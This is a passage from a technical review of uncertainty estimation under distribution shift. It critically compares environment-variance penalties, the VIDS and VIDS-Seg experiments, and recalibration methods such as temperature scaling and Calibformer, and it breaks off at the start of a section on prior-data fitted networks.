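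VarAUC therefore penalises the variance of the AUC across environments. Counting correct comparisons gives a step function, which gradient descent cannot use, so Slavutsky and Benjamini replace each step with a smooth curve:

$$A_e = \frac{1}{|D^1|\,|D^0|} \sum_{u \in D^1} \sum_{v \in D^0} \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[d(v) - d(u)]\bigr).$$

$D^1$ contains pairs from the same class, $D^0$ contains pairs from different classes, and $d$ is the distance. As $\beta$ increases, $A_e$ approaches the exact AUC.

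In the simulation, both variance penalties gave the majority's features the least weight and favoured features that work for the minority or for everyone. V-REx raised the AUC faster, but VarAUC raised it further. VarAUC has a basic limitation for uncertainty estimates, however, because the exact AUC depends only on how the confidences are ranked. Squaring every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged, so the exact AUC cannot be used to detect overconfidence.

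### When the penalty measures noise

Environments drawn at random from one dataset differ mostly by chance. If an environment's loss is the average over $m$ randomly drawn records, the expected variance between many environments is the variance of the individual losses divided by $m$. The objective becomes

$$\bar L + \frac{\tau}{m}\,\text{Var}(\text{loss of a single record}),$$

and the environments have dropped out of it. What remains is ordinary training with a penalty on unequal losses between patients.

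This penalty distorts confidence. In a group of identical patients with a 90% risk, a model that predicts 90% has a small loss for most of them and a large one for the few who stay healthy. The model can make these losses more equal by moving its prediction towards 50%. With $m = 20$, the best prediction falls to 88% for $\tau = 1$ and to 78% for $\tau = 10$. This added caution helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident about children, but it doesn't come from the simulated shifts.

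Larger random samples don't solve the problem. Suppose one record in ten belongs to a small patient, small patients have an average loss 0.3 higher than others, and losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. Differences in the mix of patients account for $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.008$ of the variance of individual losses, and chance within the groups accounts for $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Increasing $m$ shrinks both parts by the same factor, so the useful part, which comes from the mix of patients, stays at about 2% of the total.

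Choosing each environment's mix of patients on purpose helps because the environments then differ by more than chance. Two environments of 500 patients, one with 10% small patients and one with 90%, differ by 0.24 in expected loss, while chance moves each environment's loss by only about 0.03. Sampling whole classes has a similar advantage. A developer can test the penalty by shuffling the records between the environments and computing it again. If the penalty barely changes, it was measuring noise.

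### Networks that fit every record

A large network can fit its training data so well that it makes no difference how the environments' losses are combined. If it gives every training outcome a probability of 99.9%, every environment built from those records has a loss of 0.001. The average and worst-case losses are therefore also 0.001, and the variance is zero. If the network is equally confident about new small patients but correct for only three quarters of them, its loss on them is 1.73.

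Reweighting also loses its effect. In a logistic regression that separates the two classes, a record with weight $w$ and a large margin $z$ (its logit in favour of the correct class) has a loss of about

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 9 therefore acts like reducing the margin by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This matters when margins are around 3, but much less once training has pushed them to 50. Reweighting can weaken in the same way in neural networks that train for a long time.

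The warning sign is that losses are near zero in all training environments but differ clearly on held-out records. The most direct remedy is to calculate each environment's loss on records that the network did not fit. Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps the training losses from falling to near zero. Adjusting only a few parameters, such as a temperature, makes it harder to fit every record, but this helps VIDS only partly because its frozen embedding has already fitted the records.

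### Networks that ignore the environment

Meta-training can also fail through memorisation if one labelling rule holds in all environments. In VIDS, the network should use the summary of the training inputs, because its prediction for the same infant should be more uncertain after training on adults than after training on infants. But if every environment comes from the same clinic, the network can learn a fixed response to each kind of patient and ignore the summary without increasing its loss.

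The shortcut may do little harm at that one clinic, but it becomes a problem when someone gives the network another clinic's records and expects its uncertainty to adapt. A simple test is to remove all small patients from the training side and see whether the network becomes less certain about them.

One remedy is to train on environments where such gaps really occur, so that some have small patients on both the training and test sides and others have them only on the test side. The embedding must then also be trained without the missing patients. Another remedy is to vary the labelling rule, so that the network has to use each environment's records to infer which rule applies. This would not work for VIDS as designed, because its summary contains only inputs, not outcomes.

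*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes EmBER, a method for data from several real environments that has to avoid a related collapse. EmBER makes a separate prediction based on each training environment and averages these predictions, giving more weight to environments where the new input is more plausible. Each training record comes from only one environment, and if training used just that environment, the model would never learn how to weight several. EmBER therefore trains a network to estimate the weights and uses them in training as well as in prediction. When the team applied it to telling quasars from stars in a new region of the sky, EmBER gave the largest weight to the training region whose brightness distribution was most like the new region's.

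### Do penalties beat plain training?

On butterflies and faces, all the penalties that Slavutsky and Benjamini tried improved at least somewhat on plain training, and VarAUC improved on it most. The newer EmBER study has a broader comparison covering five tasks, with the same network and the same split into training and test environments for all methods within each task. One of the methods, Fishr, penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients. Lower NLL and higher AUC are better.

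| Task | Measure | Plain | IRM | V-REx | Fishr | EmBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | NLL | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.319 |
| Coloured digits | NLL | 0.863 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.917 | 0.519 |
| Quasars and stars | NLL | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.382 | 0.384 | 0.221 |
| Colorectal cancer from gut bacteria | NLL | 1.685 | 1.548 | 0.903 | 1.449 | 0.850 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | AUC | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.740 |

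The three established penalties rarely improved accuracy. On quasars they reached 89.1% to 89.4%, compared with 89.7% for plain training. IRM produced the clearest gain, raising accuracy on the coloured digits from 65.0% to 74.7%, but that task is a simulation in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

On the cancer data, V-REx nearly halved the NLL while accuracy fell from 58.7% to 57.1%, so the improvement must have come from making a badly overconfident model more cautious. Its probabilities were still not useful. A model that gave every patient a 50% risk would have had an NLL of 0.693, better than any method in the comparison, including EmBER.

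EmBER did best on all five tasks, though its lead over V-REx on the cancer data could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.54$). Its penalty follows from its model of how environments differ, rather than being chosen in advance. The model assumes that hidden states, such as types of patient, become more or less common while their links to the measurements and the outcome stay the same. Because changes in how common these states are can change $p(y \mid x)$, the results do not directly show how the methods compare under pure covariate shift.

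A simpler alternative is to rebalance the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines text classifiers trained on several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals with different rates of drug abuse. Such a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital's style and fail when the rates change. This too is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. The toolkit extends DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's standard framework for comparing methods under one training protocol, and includes 19 methods, among them IRM and worst-group training. Tan and colleagues found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Removing it requires knowing each record's source, which a developer who simulates unknown shifts does not know.

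## What the experiments with VIDS show

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with other methods in eleven experiments: two simulations, three with distorted photographs, three with faces and three with tables of numbers. VIDS had the best or joint-best result in all of them. But they reported calibration error for only one experiment, a simulation. For the others, they reported accuracy or the size of the prediction errors, which don't measure whether the stated confidence is right. Fischer and Özkan Elsen later examined the uncertainty on heart ultrasounds, but they measured where in a picture the model is uncertain, not whether it is uncertain enough.

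### The competing methods

All three rivals in the original experiments tie uncertainty to how unusual an input is compared with the training data:

- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer of a network can stretch the differences between inputs, and uses an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer.
- DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) trains a network to preserve distances between inputs and puts a Gaussian process on top of its features.
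- DUL (density uncertainty layers), which Blei helped to develop, adds a training term that raises uncertainty for inputs that are improbable under the training distribution.

### Two simulations

In the regression, the outcome $y$ is $x$ plus noise that grows with $x$. The 500 training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the 500 test inputs between 0 and 1. In the classification, the probability of a positive outcome is $\sigma(-5 + 10x)$. The training data exclude inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, where this probability rises from 12% to 88%, but the test data include them. All methods use a network with one hidden layer of eight units. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the typical size of a prediction error.

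| Method | Regression: RMSE | Classification: accuracy | Classification: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 0.880 | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 0.844 | 0.099 |

The regression problem is easy. If the noise has a standard deviation of $x/10$, the interpretation that fits the results, even the true line would have an RMSE of 0.058. An ordinary straight-line fit to the 500 training points would get about the same, which is better than all four methods. SNGP did worse than predicting the training average for every input, which would give an RMSE of 0.39.

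Using a straight line as the true relation probably explains much of the ranking. When extrapolating beyond 0.5, a Gaussian process with a common kernel drifts back towards its prior mean, whereas a small network with a linear last layer can continue the line. If the true relation flattened out after 0.5, continuing the line would give wrong predictions. VIDS also had the lowest RMSE when Slavutsky and Blei ended the training range at 0.25 or 0.75, but the relation was still a straight line.

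The paper also states that only VIDS captured the correct variance structure, meaning that its error band widens with $x$ as the noise does. VIDS computes this band from the differences between parameter draws, which should reflect lack of data. With 500 points to fit the line, this uncertainty should be about 0.01 at $x = 1$, a tenth of the noise. If the band matches the noise in size as well as shape, it is much too wide as an estimate of parameter uncertainty. The paper doesn't report coverage, the share of test outcomes that fall inside the band, which would have shown whether the band is at least useful for prediction.

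The classification experiment is the only one with a calibration result. Accuracy is not very informative here, because VIDS and DUL both come close to the roughly 90.6% that even the true probabilities would give. VIDS has the lower calibration error, 0.011 against 0.018 for DUL. About a quarter of the test inputs lie in the gap, so a calibration error of 0.04 there would add only 0.01 to the total. Separate figures for the gap and the edges would have been more informative.

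Slavutsky and Blei also do not give the number of bins, so it is unclear how they computed the error. With ten equally filled bins and 500 test cases, a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.025 by chance. They must have either used fewer bins, which can hide errors that cancel, or compared the predictions with the true probabilities, which are known in a simulation.

Neither simulation tests the idea that a random subsample may match the shifted population. Half of the test inputs in the regression, and a quarter in the classification, lie where there are no training data, so no resample can contain them. If VIDS handles these inputs well, that must be due to the adaptive prior or to how the network extrapolates.

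Slavutsky and Blei's argument against distance-based methods involves two cases, one with training data at the extremes and one with training data close to the boundary between the classes. Their classification simulation covers only the first. Simulating the second would be informative because the adaptive prior might do badly there. It favours undecided predictions wherever the records allow them, even if the model would have been right.

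### Photographs, faces and tables

For the photographs, Slavutsky and Blei took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 90% clean and 10% distorted, and tested on 5,000 with the proportions reversed. They did this separately for defocus blur, glass blur and reduced contrast. For the faces, they trained on 500 images from the CelebA collection. In each of three experiments, 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images had a certain attribute:

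| Attribute whose share changes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Pale skin | Blond hair |
| Heavy makeup | Male or not |
| Gray hair | Blond hair |

VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six experiments, averaged over ten repetitions.

These shifts are milder than they look, because the model has already received examples of the new kind of input: 500 distorted photographs in one case and 50 faces without the attribute in the other. A clinic in the same position would have records for some children, and could give those records more weight in training or hold some back to check the model's confidence on children. In the last experiment, at most 50 of the 500 training images are likely to show blond hair, because people with gray hair are rarely blond. Blond people are a minority in the collection, so a model that never predicts "blond" would be right for most of the test images. Accuracy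 is therefore a weak measure for this task, and Slavutsky and Blei do not report how often each answer occurs.

The tabular data came from three standard regression datasets, on Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. A clustering algorithm divided each dataset into two groups without using the outcome. Most of the training data came from the group whose records were more spread out, and most of the test data came from the more compact group. VIDS had the lowest average RMSE on all three datasets, although the wording in a caption is weaker ("lowest or comparable"). DUE did poorly on house prices and concrete, and DUL did poorly on wine.

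Training on a varied group and testing on a uniform one is easier than the reverse, which would be closer to the situation of a clinic that has data on only one kind of patient and then sees many others. The paper also describes the model inconsistently, as a linear regression in the main text and as a network with several layers in the appendix.

None of the nine experiments on real data includes a calibration error, an NLL or a coverage figure. Judged by accuracy, a model with 80% accuracy and 95% average confidence would beat one with 78% accuracy and 78% confidence, though the second is far more trustworthy. In the abstract of the conference version, Slavutsky and Blei nevertheless report "substantially improved uncertainty estimates" on both synthetic and real-world data. The measured evidence for that is the difference between 0.011 and 0.018 in one simulation. The guarantee about subsamples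 could apply to the photographs and faces, where they didn't measure calibration, but not to the simulation, where they did. Even for the photographs and faces, training almost certainly never included a sample with the reversed ratio.

### Tuning and missing baselines

The settings of a method, such as its learning rate, can decide a close comparison. According to the main text, Slavutsky and Blei chose the settings of all four methods by average performance on 50 synthetic test environments of ten cases each. According to the appendix, they chose them on one repetition of an experiment, which they then excluded, and for the images they used separate tasks with pixelated photographs and with faces whose blurriness changes. The first procedure needs only the training data. The second may have used labelled examples from a real shift of a similar type, which a developer facing an unknown shift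 doesn't have. Both procedures treat the four methods alike, but they select for accuracy or RMSE, so a competing method may have ended up with settings that are bad for its calibration.

The competing methods also trained for a long time on little data. On the photographs, SNGP trained for 100,000 steps of 100 images each, or 2,000 passes through the training set, and DUE and DUL made 500 passes. Slavutsky and Blei say that SNGP overfits in the regression. VIDS starts from an ordinary pretrained network and trains only the inference network, for 25 steps on the photographs. Slavutsky and Blei do not state how long the pretraining took.

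That ordinary network is the most obvious missing baseline. It already has a last layer and can make predictions, so its accuracy would show how much the rest of VIDS adds. The comparison also lacks a deep ensemble, although ensembles did best on distorted CIFAR-10 images in earlier tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Without these baselines, VIDS may rank first of the four methods only because the other three did badly.

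### No test of the synthetic environments alone

VIDS combines an adaptive prior, an inference network and synthetic environments. The preprint has no ablation, an experiment that removes each component in turn to find out which of them helps. The most important comparison here would keep the adaptive prior and train the inference network on inputs drawn from the whole training set, without dividing them into environments.

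Dividing the test inputs into environments may make little difference. As in Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulation, it should matter only through the penalty, whose weight in VIDS is just 0.001. Running all six image experiments ten times without environments would test this. It would take under a day on a single GPU, since one repetition on images took less than 18 minutes.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the original experiments. The only later use of VIDS seems to be VIDS-Seg, by a different team, though Fischer and Özkan Elsen thank Slavutsky for code and advice.

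### From adult to infant hearts

VIDS-Seg is a harder test because the shift is real, the training data contain no children, and one of the two competing methods is an ensemble of ten networks. The other, PHiSeg, is designed to represent disagreement between experts about where an outline should run. All three methods learn to outline the left ventricle from more than 10,000 adult ultrasound studies. Fischer and Özkan Elsen then test them on 304 images of infants, the only age group where accuracy dropped clearly, and 5,492 images of older children.

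Fischer and Özkan Elsen train VIDS-Seg with 40 synthetic environments of 32 images each. Samples this small differ more from the full data than the training sides in the original experiments, which had at least 500 cases. A feature's average varies between environments by about 18% of its standard deviation, compared with 4% before, so the inference network has more opportunity to learn what the summary of the training set means. They also give the prior a weight of 0.1, at least ten times its weight in the original experiments.

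Their main measure is the normalised cross-correlation, or NCC. For each image they make two maps. One holds the entropy $H_p$ of the prediction at each pixel $p$, which is highest at a probability of 50%. The other holds the error $E_p$. The NCC is the correlation between the two maps over all $P$ pixels:

$$\text{NCC} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \frac{(H_p - \bar H)(E_p - \bar E)}{\sigma_H\,\sigma_E}.$$

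An invented picture with four pixels, of which the model gets the last two wrong, shows what this measures:

| Entropy at the four pixels | NCC |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 |

The second model is uncertain in the right places but only a fifth as uncertain as the first, and its NCC is just as good. A model with a high NCC can therefore help a doctor see which part of an outline to check, but it may still be overconfident.

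Fischer and Özkan Elsen measured the NCC before and after temperature scaling fitted on adults.

| Method | Infants | Infants, scaled | Older children | Older children, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| PHiSeg | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

VIDS-Seg does clearly better than the ensemble, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. For infants, the p-value is 0.00000002 before scaling and 0.00002 after. Given the reported effect sizes, these p-values correspond to a test on about 55 infants, not 304 independent cases. Scaling closes part of the gap. A scaled ensemble is about as good as VIDS-Seg without scaling, so anyone who already has an ensemble can get much of the improvement by scaling it with a single number.

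The results are less favourable to Fischer and Özkan Elsen's explanation that the lead comes from a posterior that responds to unfamiliar inputs. If so, the lead should be largest for infants, but it is 0.13 for infants and 0.15 for older children, or 0.08 and 0.11 after scaling. They also conclude that ensembles remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but the NCC cannot establish this, and the ensemble's NCC is slightly higher for infants than for older children. They do not report the direct check, which would be to compare the average entropy of VIDS-Seg on the two groups. The entropy should be higher for infants if the method works as intended.

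VIDS-Seg's lead over the ensemble could also come from a difference in training loss. The networks in the ensemble train on a mixture of cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, and Dice loss, which rewards overlap with the expert's outline. VIDS-Seg starts with the same mixture but then replaces the last layer and trains the new one with cross-entropy and the prior. This alone could make its probabilities less extreme near the edge of the ventricle, where most errors occur. Retraining the last layers of the ensemble with cross-entropy would test this. Another useful control would be a blurred band of fixed width around the outline of a single network, because any method that is uncertain near the edge gets a fairly good NCC. As with the original VIDS, no experiment removes the adaptive prior or the synthetic environments.

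### Detecting weak hearts

Doctors use the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

$$\text{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}.$$

A ventricle that holds 10 ml when full and 4 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60%. Fischer and Özkan Elsen count anything below 50% as a malfunction. For older children, the three methods estimated the ejection fraction about equally well. For infants, VIDS-Seg had the smallest average error, and its errors varied less from patient to patient. Its AUC for detecting a malfunction in infants was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg.

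The uncertainty maps play no part in this result, although Fischer and Özkan Elsen present it as a benefit of better uncertainty. Each method produces several outlines per image and averages the ejection fractions calculated from them, so the AUROC measures the quality of the average prediction. The increase from 0.90 to 0.94 may also be partly due to chance. Each study supplies two images, so the 304 images come from about 152 studies, and the number of infants with a malfunction is not given. If it was 20, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise because they share the same patients, but there is no confidence interval for the difference.

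Fischer and Özkan Elsen want VIDS-Seg to alert a doctor when the entropy of an image exceeds a threshold. To test this, they would need to compute one uncertainty score per image and count how many bad outlines the alerts catch at a given rate of false alarms. They have not done this yet, and caution that the entropy may need further calibration before it can serve as an alert on its own.

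## Recalibrating a finished model on altered data

Recalibration takes less work than training an inference network, as VIDS does, because the developer only fits a small correction to the finished model's confidence, using labelled records held back from training. Temperature scaling fitted on data from adults improved the uncertainty maps of infant hearts, and fitting the correction on altered copies of the held-back records may prepare the model for other shifts too.

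### Temperature scaling

A classifier gives each class $c$ a raw score $z_c$. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the temperature $T$ with the lowest NLL on the held-back records.

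With two possible outcomes, $T$ divides the logit. A confidence of 0.90 has a logit of 2.2, and $T = 2$ halves this to 1.1, which is a confidence of 0.75. In the opening clinic example, the model was right for exactly that share of children at 0.90 confidence. But the same temperature lowers 0.60 only to 0.55, and no finite temperature would lower it to 0.50, the model's accuracy on children at that confidence level.

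Fitting a temperature to the clinic's figures gives these calibration errors:

| Records used for fitting | $T$ | Adults | Children | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.065 |
| Both | 1.43 | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| Children | 2.06 | 0.114 | 0.023 | 0.049 |

The model is already calibrated on adults, so fitting the temperature on adults changes nothing, and the adult records contain no evidence that children need a different temperature. Fitting a single temperature on both groups makes the model underconfident about adults and overconfident about children. These two errors cancel, so the error measured on everyone together is almost zero.

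### Fitting the correction on noisy images

Tomani and colleagues fit the correction on images with random noise, in four steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the validation set and divide the range from there down to chance into ten even levels. For a network with ten classes and 91% accuracy, the levels are 91%, 82% and so on down to 10%.
2. For each level, search for the amount of noise that brings accuracy down to it.
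3. Make each pixel of a validation image randomly brighter or darker by an amount that depends on the noise level, and keep the image's label.
4. Fit an ordinary calibrator on the noisy images.

Besides temperature scaling, they tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw confidence to observed accuracy. They tested the calibrators on 28 kinds of alteration that played no part in the fitting: nine geometric changes, such as rotation and zoom, for CIFAR-10, and 19 corruptions, such as blur and snow, for ImageNet. Each had ten strengths. The table gives the mean calibration error for six of the 11 networks:

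| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
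| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNetB7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |

Recalibrating on noisy images improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling for nine. The error of temperature scaling doubled for VGG19 on ImageNet, although the paper describes the method as better for every architecture.

A likely reason is that the noise was too strong. It reduces accuracy to chance, which is 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas one network's accuracy was between 6% and 57% under the strongest test corruptions. A temperature fitted to the harsher shift makes a network underconfident under a milder one. On CIFAR-10, most of the geometric changes also went as far as reducing accuracy to about chance, and the gains from temperature scaling were larger.

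Matching the range of accuracy may matter more than making the noise resemble the real shift. When the team fitted the temperature for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 using blur, spatter, speckle noise and stronger colours, the error was 0.102, compared with 0.053 when they used generic noise.

The improvement does not extend to unshifted data. On clean ImageNet images, a temperature fitted on noise left the calibration error about as high as with no calibration. The averages in the table partly hide this, because Tomani and colleagues compute one calibration error across all ten strengths of an alteration, so underconfidence at mild strengths can cancel overconfidence at severe ones.

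Isotonic regression fitted on noisy images was about as well calibrated on clean images as the standard methods. But it can change the predicted class, and its accuracy fell substantially when the validation set was small. On shifted ImageNet images, its NLL was worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling for all seven networks, probably because isotonic regression fits a step function, which can give the true class a probability close to zero.

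### What one shared adjustment can correct

Both calibrators treat all predictions with the same scores alike. In the clinic, this means that everyone with a raw confidence of 0.90 gets the same corrected value. If a share $\pi$ of these patients are children, the correct value is

$$(1-\pi) \times 0.90 + \pi \times 0.75 = 0.90 - 0.15\,\pi.$$

That is 0.90 for a clinic with only adults, 0.75 for the children's ward and 0.825 for an even mix. Isotonic regression can fit any one of these mixes perfectly, including the 0.50 that no temperature could produce, but not two at once. Simulating more environments doesn't remove this limit, because it only changes the mix the calibrator is fitted to.

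A shared adjustment can still work across many shifts if raw confidence falls as the shift grows. Raw confidence is then mostly low for heavily distorted images and high for clean ones, so a flexible curve can correct the two differently. This probably explains why isotonic regression did well on both. Such a curve would not help in the clinic, where the children's raw confidences were the same as the adults'.

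### A different temperature for each input or batch

To treat children and adults differently, a calibrator needs more information than the confidence. The method of Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, uses the features that the network computes from the input. It requires labelled data from several domains, such as 20 hospitals, and aims to work at a 21st:

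1. Fit a separate temperature for each domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts a domain's temperature from the features of its records.
3. For a new input, predict a temperature from its features and use it to scale the scores.

Simulated environments can serve as the domains. One of the three tests used ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Yu and colleagues fitted the method on clean images and on severities 1 and 5, then tested it on the severities in between. The other tests used microscope images of cells from different experiments and photographs of landmarks from different contributors. With a ResNet-50, the mean calibration error on new domains was:

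| Data | Domains for fitting | New domains | Uncalibrated | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 31 | 45 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Cells | 4 | 14 | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmarks | 30 | 14 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The corrupted photographs are the easiest test, since every new domain lies between two known severities of the same corruption. The result on cells is stronger evidence because the shifts were real and only four domains were available for fitting. The 30 domains of landmarks brought a much smaller gain, so the number of domains evidently matters less than whether they resemble the new one.

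Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. One of its terms is the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of the known domains. An infant unlike any patient in those domains is again the difficult case. The linear regression has to extrapolate for such an infant, and the temperature it predicts could even be zero or negative.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, by Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), describes a way to choose a temperature for a batch of unlabelled test images. The developer corrupts the validation images at several intensities and fits a temperature to each altered copy. The developer then compares the model's mean confidence on the test batch with its mean confidence on each copy, and uses the temperature of the closest one. In one example, the test images had an elastic distortion and the six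 validation copies had different degrees of pixelation. The copy with the closest mean confidence also gave the lowest calibration error.

Matching assumes that equal mean confidence implies equal accuracy. In the clinic, mean confidence is 78% for both adults and children, so the method would choose the unaltered copy and leave the children's error at 0.13. Salvador and colleagues also fitted a single temperature to all the copies together and report that this worked as well as matching.

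### One calibrator for many language models

With language models, both the questions and the model can be new to the calibrator. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) treat each combination of a language model and a dataset as an environment. They train one calibrator, Calibformer, for classification tasks where the prompt contains a few labelled examples.

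The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it, and the calibrator uses these predictions as a small test of the model. The calibrator receives five numbers for each position: the two highest class probabilities, whether the previous prediction was correct, the probability given to the previous true label, and the squared error of that probability. It uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the actual question is correct.

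Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten datasets. They also simulated kinds of miscalibration that were rare among these 30 combinations, by rescaling the models' scores and by replacing true labels with random draws from the models' predictions. The test used four other language models and eight other datasets, four of them in the case of Gemini. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the mean calibration errors were:

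| Unseen language model | Uncalibrated | Best temperature fitted on the prompt's examples | Calibformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

Further experiments on the first three models give some evidence of how many environments are enough. Across a range of prompt lengths, Calibformer reduced the mean error from 0.181 to 0.054 with all the training datasets and to 0.058 with half of them, so half of them gave 97% of the reduction. Dhar and colleagues don't report the error for smaller shares. They also mapped the confidence and accuracy patterns of the training and test combinations in two dimensions. On this map, three models and ten datasets covered the test combinations much better than two models and five datasets. Such maps distort distances,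 so the error figures are better evidence.

The calibrator's inputs and outputs affected its error more than the number of datasets did. When the calibrator also received a numerical representation of each text, the error rose to 0.085 because it memorised the training tasks. When it predicted a temperature instead of a confidence, the error was 0.075. A logistic regression on summary statistics reached 0.057, close to the full transformer's error.

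Calibformer needs a handful of labelled examples from the new task. A clinic using it would need a few infants with known diagnoses, and those cases would already reveal some of the problem.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

When a model's estimated accuracy on unlabelled data falls below its average confidence, the model may be overconfident. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train an accuracy estimator, MetaEvaluator, on simulated shifts. For image classification, a generator changes the lighting, materials, camera position, background or weather. For turning questions into database queries, language models generate new databases, queries and wordings.

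The team draws 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples each from millions of such examples. For each subset and each model in a reference pool, they compute three measures of how far the model's internal representations of the subset are from those of its training data. A small network learns to predict accuracy from these measures and a list of numbers that describes the model. For a new model, the developer adjusts only that list, using labelled simulated subsets, and can then estimate the model's accuracy on unlabelled data.

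On models outside the pool, the estimates were off by an average of 3.66 percentage points for database queries and 3.76 for images, while the best competing methods were off by more than 9 points. Accuracy improved with the number of subsets up to 30,000 and hardly at all beyond that. In a separate test, the error rose from 3.06 points to 5.23 when the simulated data covered at most half of the usual range, and to 6.84 when it covered at most a quarter. The error reached 7.47 points when the reference pool contained few of the test architectures.

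With an estimate of this kind, the clinic could have noticed the drop in accuracy on children. It could then choose a temperature, here about 2.3, that lowers average confidence to the estimated 65%. But with an error of 3.7 points in either direction, the temperature could fall anywhere between 1.8 and 3.2. The estimate also applies to the ward as a whole and cannot identify the patients for whom the model is overconfident.

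### Using inputs from the new population

A developer who already has unlabelled inputs from the new population doesn't have to guess the shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss*, by Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), begins with the exact condition under which calibration survives a covariate shift. For every confidence level $s$, the average true probability must be the same in both populations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}(x \mid s)}\bigl[p(y \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{use}}(x \mid s)}\bigl[p(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

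The two populations may otherwise be very different. In the clinic, the condition fails because the model is right less often for children than for adults at the same confidence.

The method adds a penalty for violating this condition to the usual training loss, so it changes the classifier itself. Since the true probabilities are unknown, Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra output layer that they train on labelled data from the original population. They compared the method with ordinary temperature scaling and with PseudoCal, which calibrates on synthetic images made by blending existing ones:

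| Shift and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | PseudoCal | Expectation Consistency Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches, ViT-L | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.129 |
| Other digits to street numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.524 | 0.215 |

Temperature scaling barely helped with either shift. PseudoCal came close to the new method on sketches but not on street numbers, where its synthetic images were evidently a poor substitute for the real ones. The new method still had an error of 0.215 on street numbers, compared with 0.010 for calibration with labels from the new population.

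Part of the remaining error may come from the extra output layer, which uses the same internal features as the classifier and also has to extrapolate. If it overestimates accuracy for infants just as the classifier does, the penalty can be close to zero while the model remains overconfident. Dong and colleagues did not include calibrators fitted on noisy images, so their results don't show how much the real inputs improve on random noise.

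## Networks pretrained on synthetic datasets with shifted inputs

Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) in 2021. A PFN learns from millions of small datasets generated by a computer program, whereas resampling and recalibration start from collected data. After this pretraining, the network can use a user's labelled dataset to predict outcomes for new cases without further training. Because the program also generates the inputs, its designer can give the new cases in the synthetic datasets a different distribution from the labelled ones, including kinds of input that the user's records lack.

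### Learning to predict from a whole dataset

Pretraining repeats four steps:

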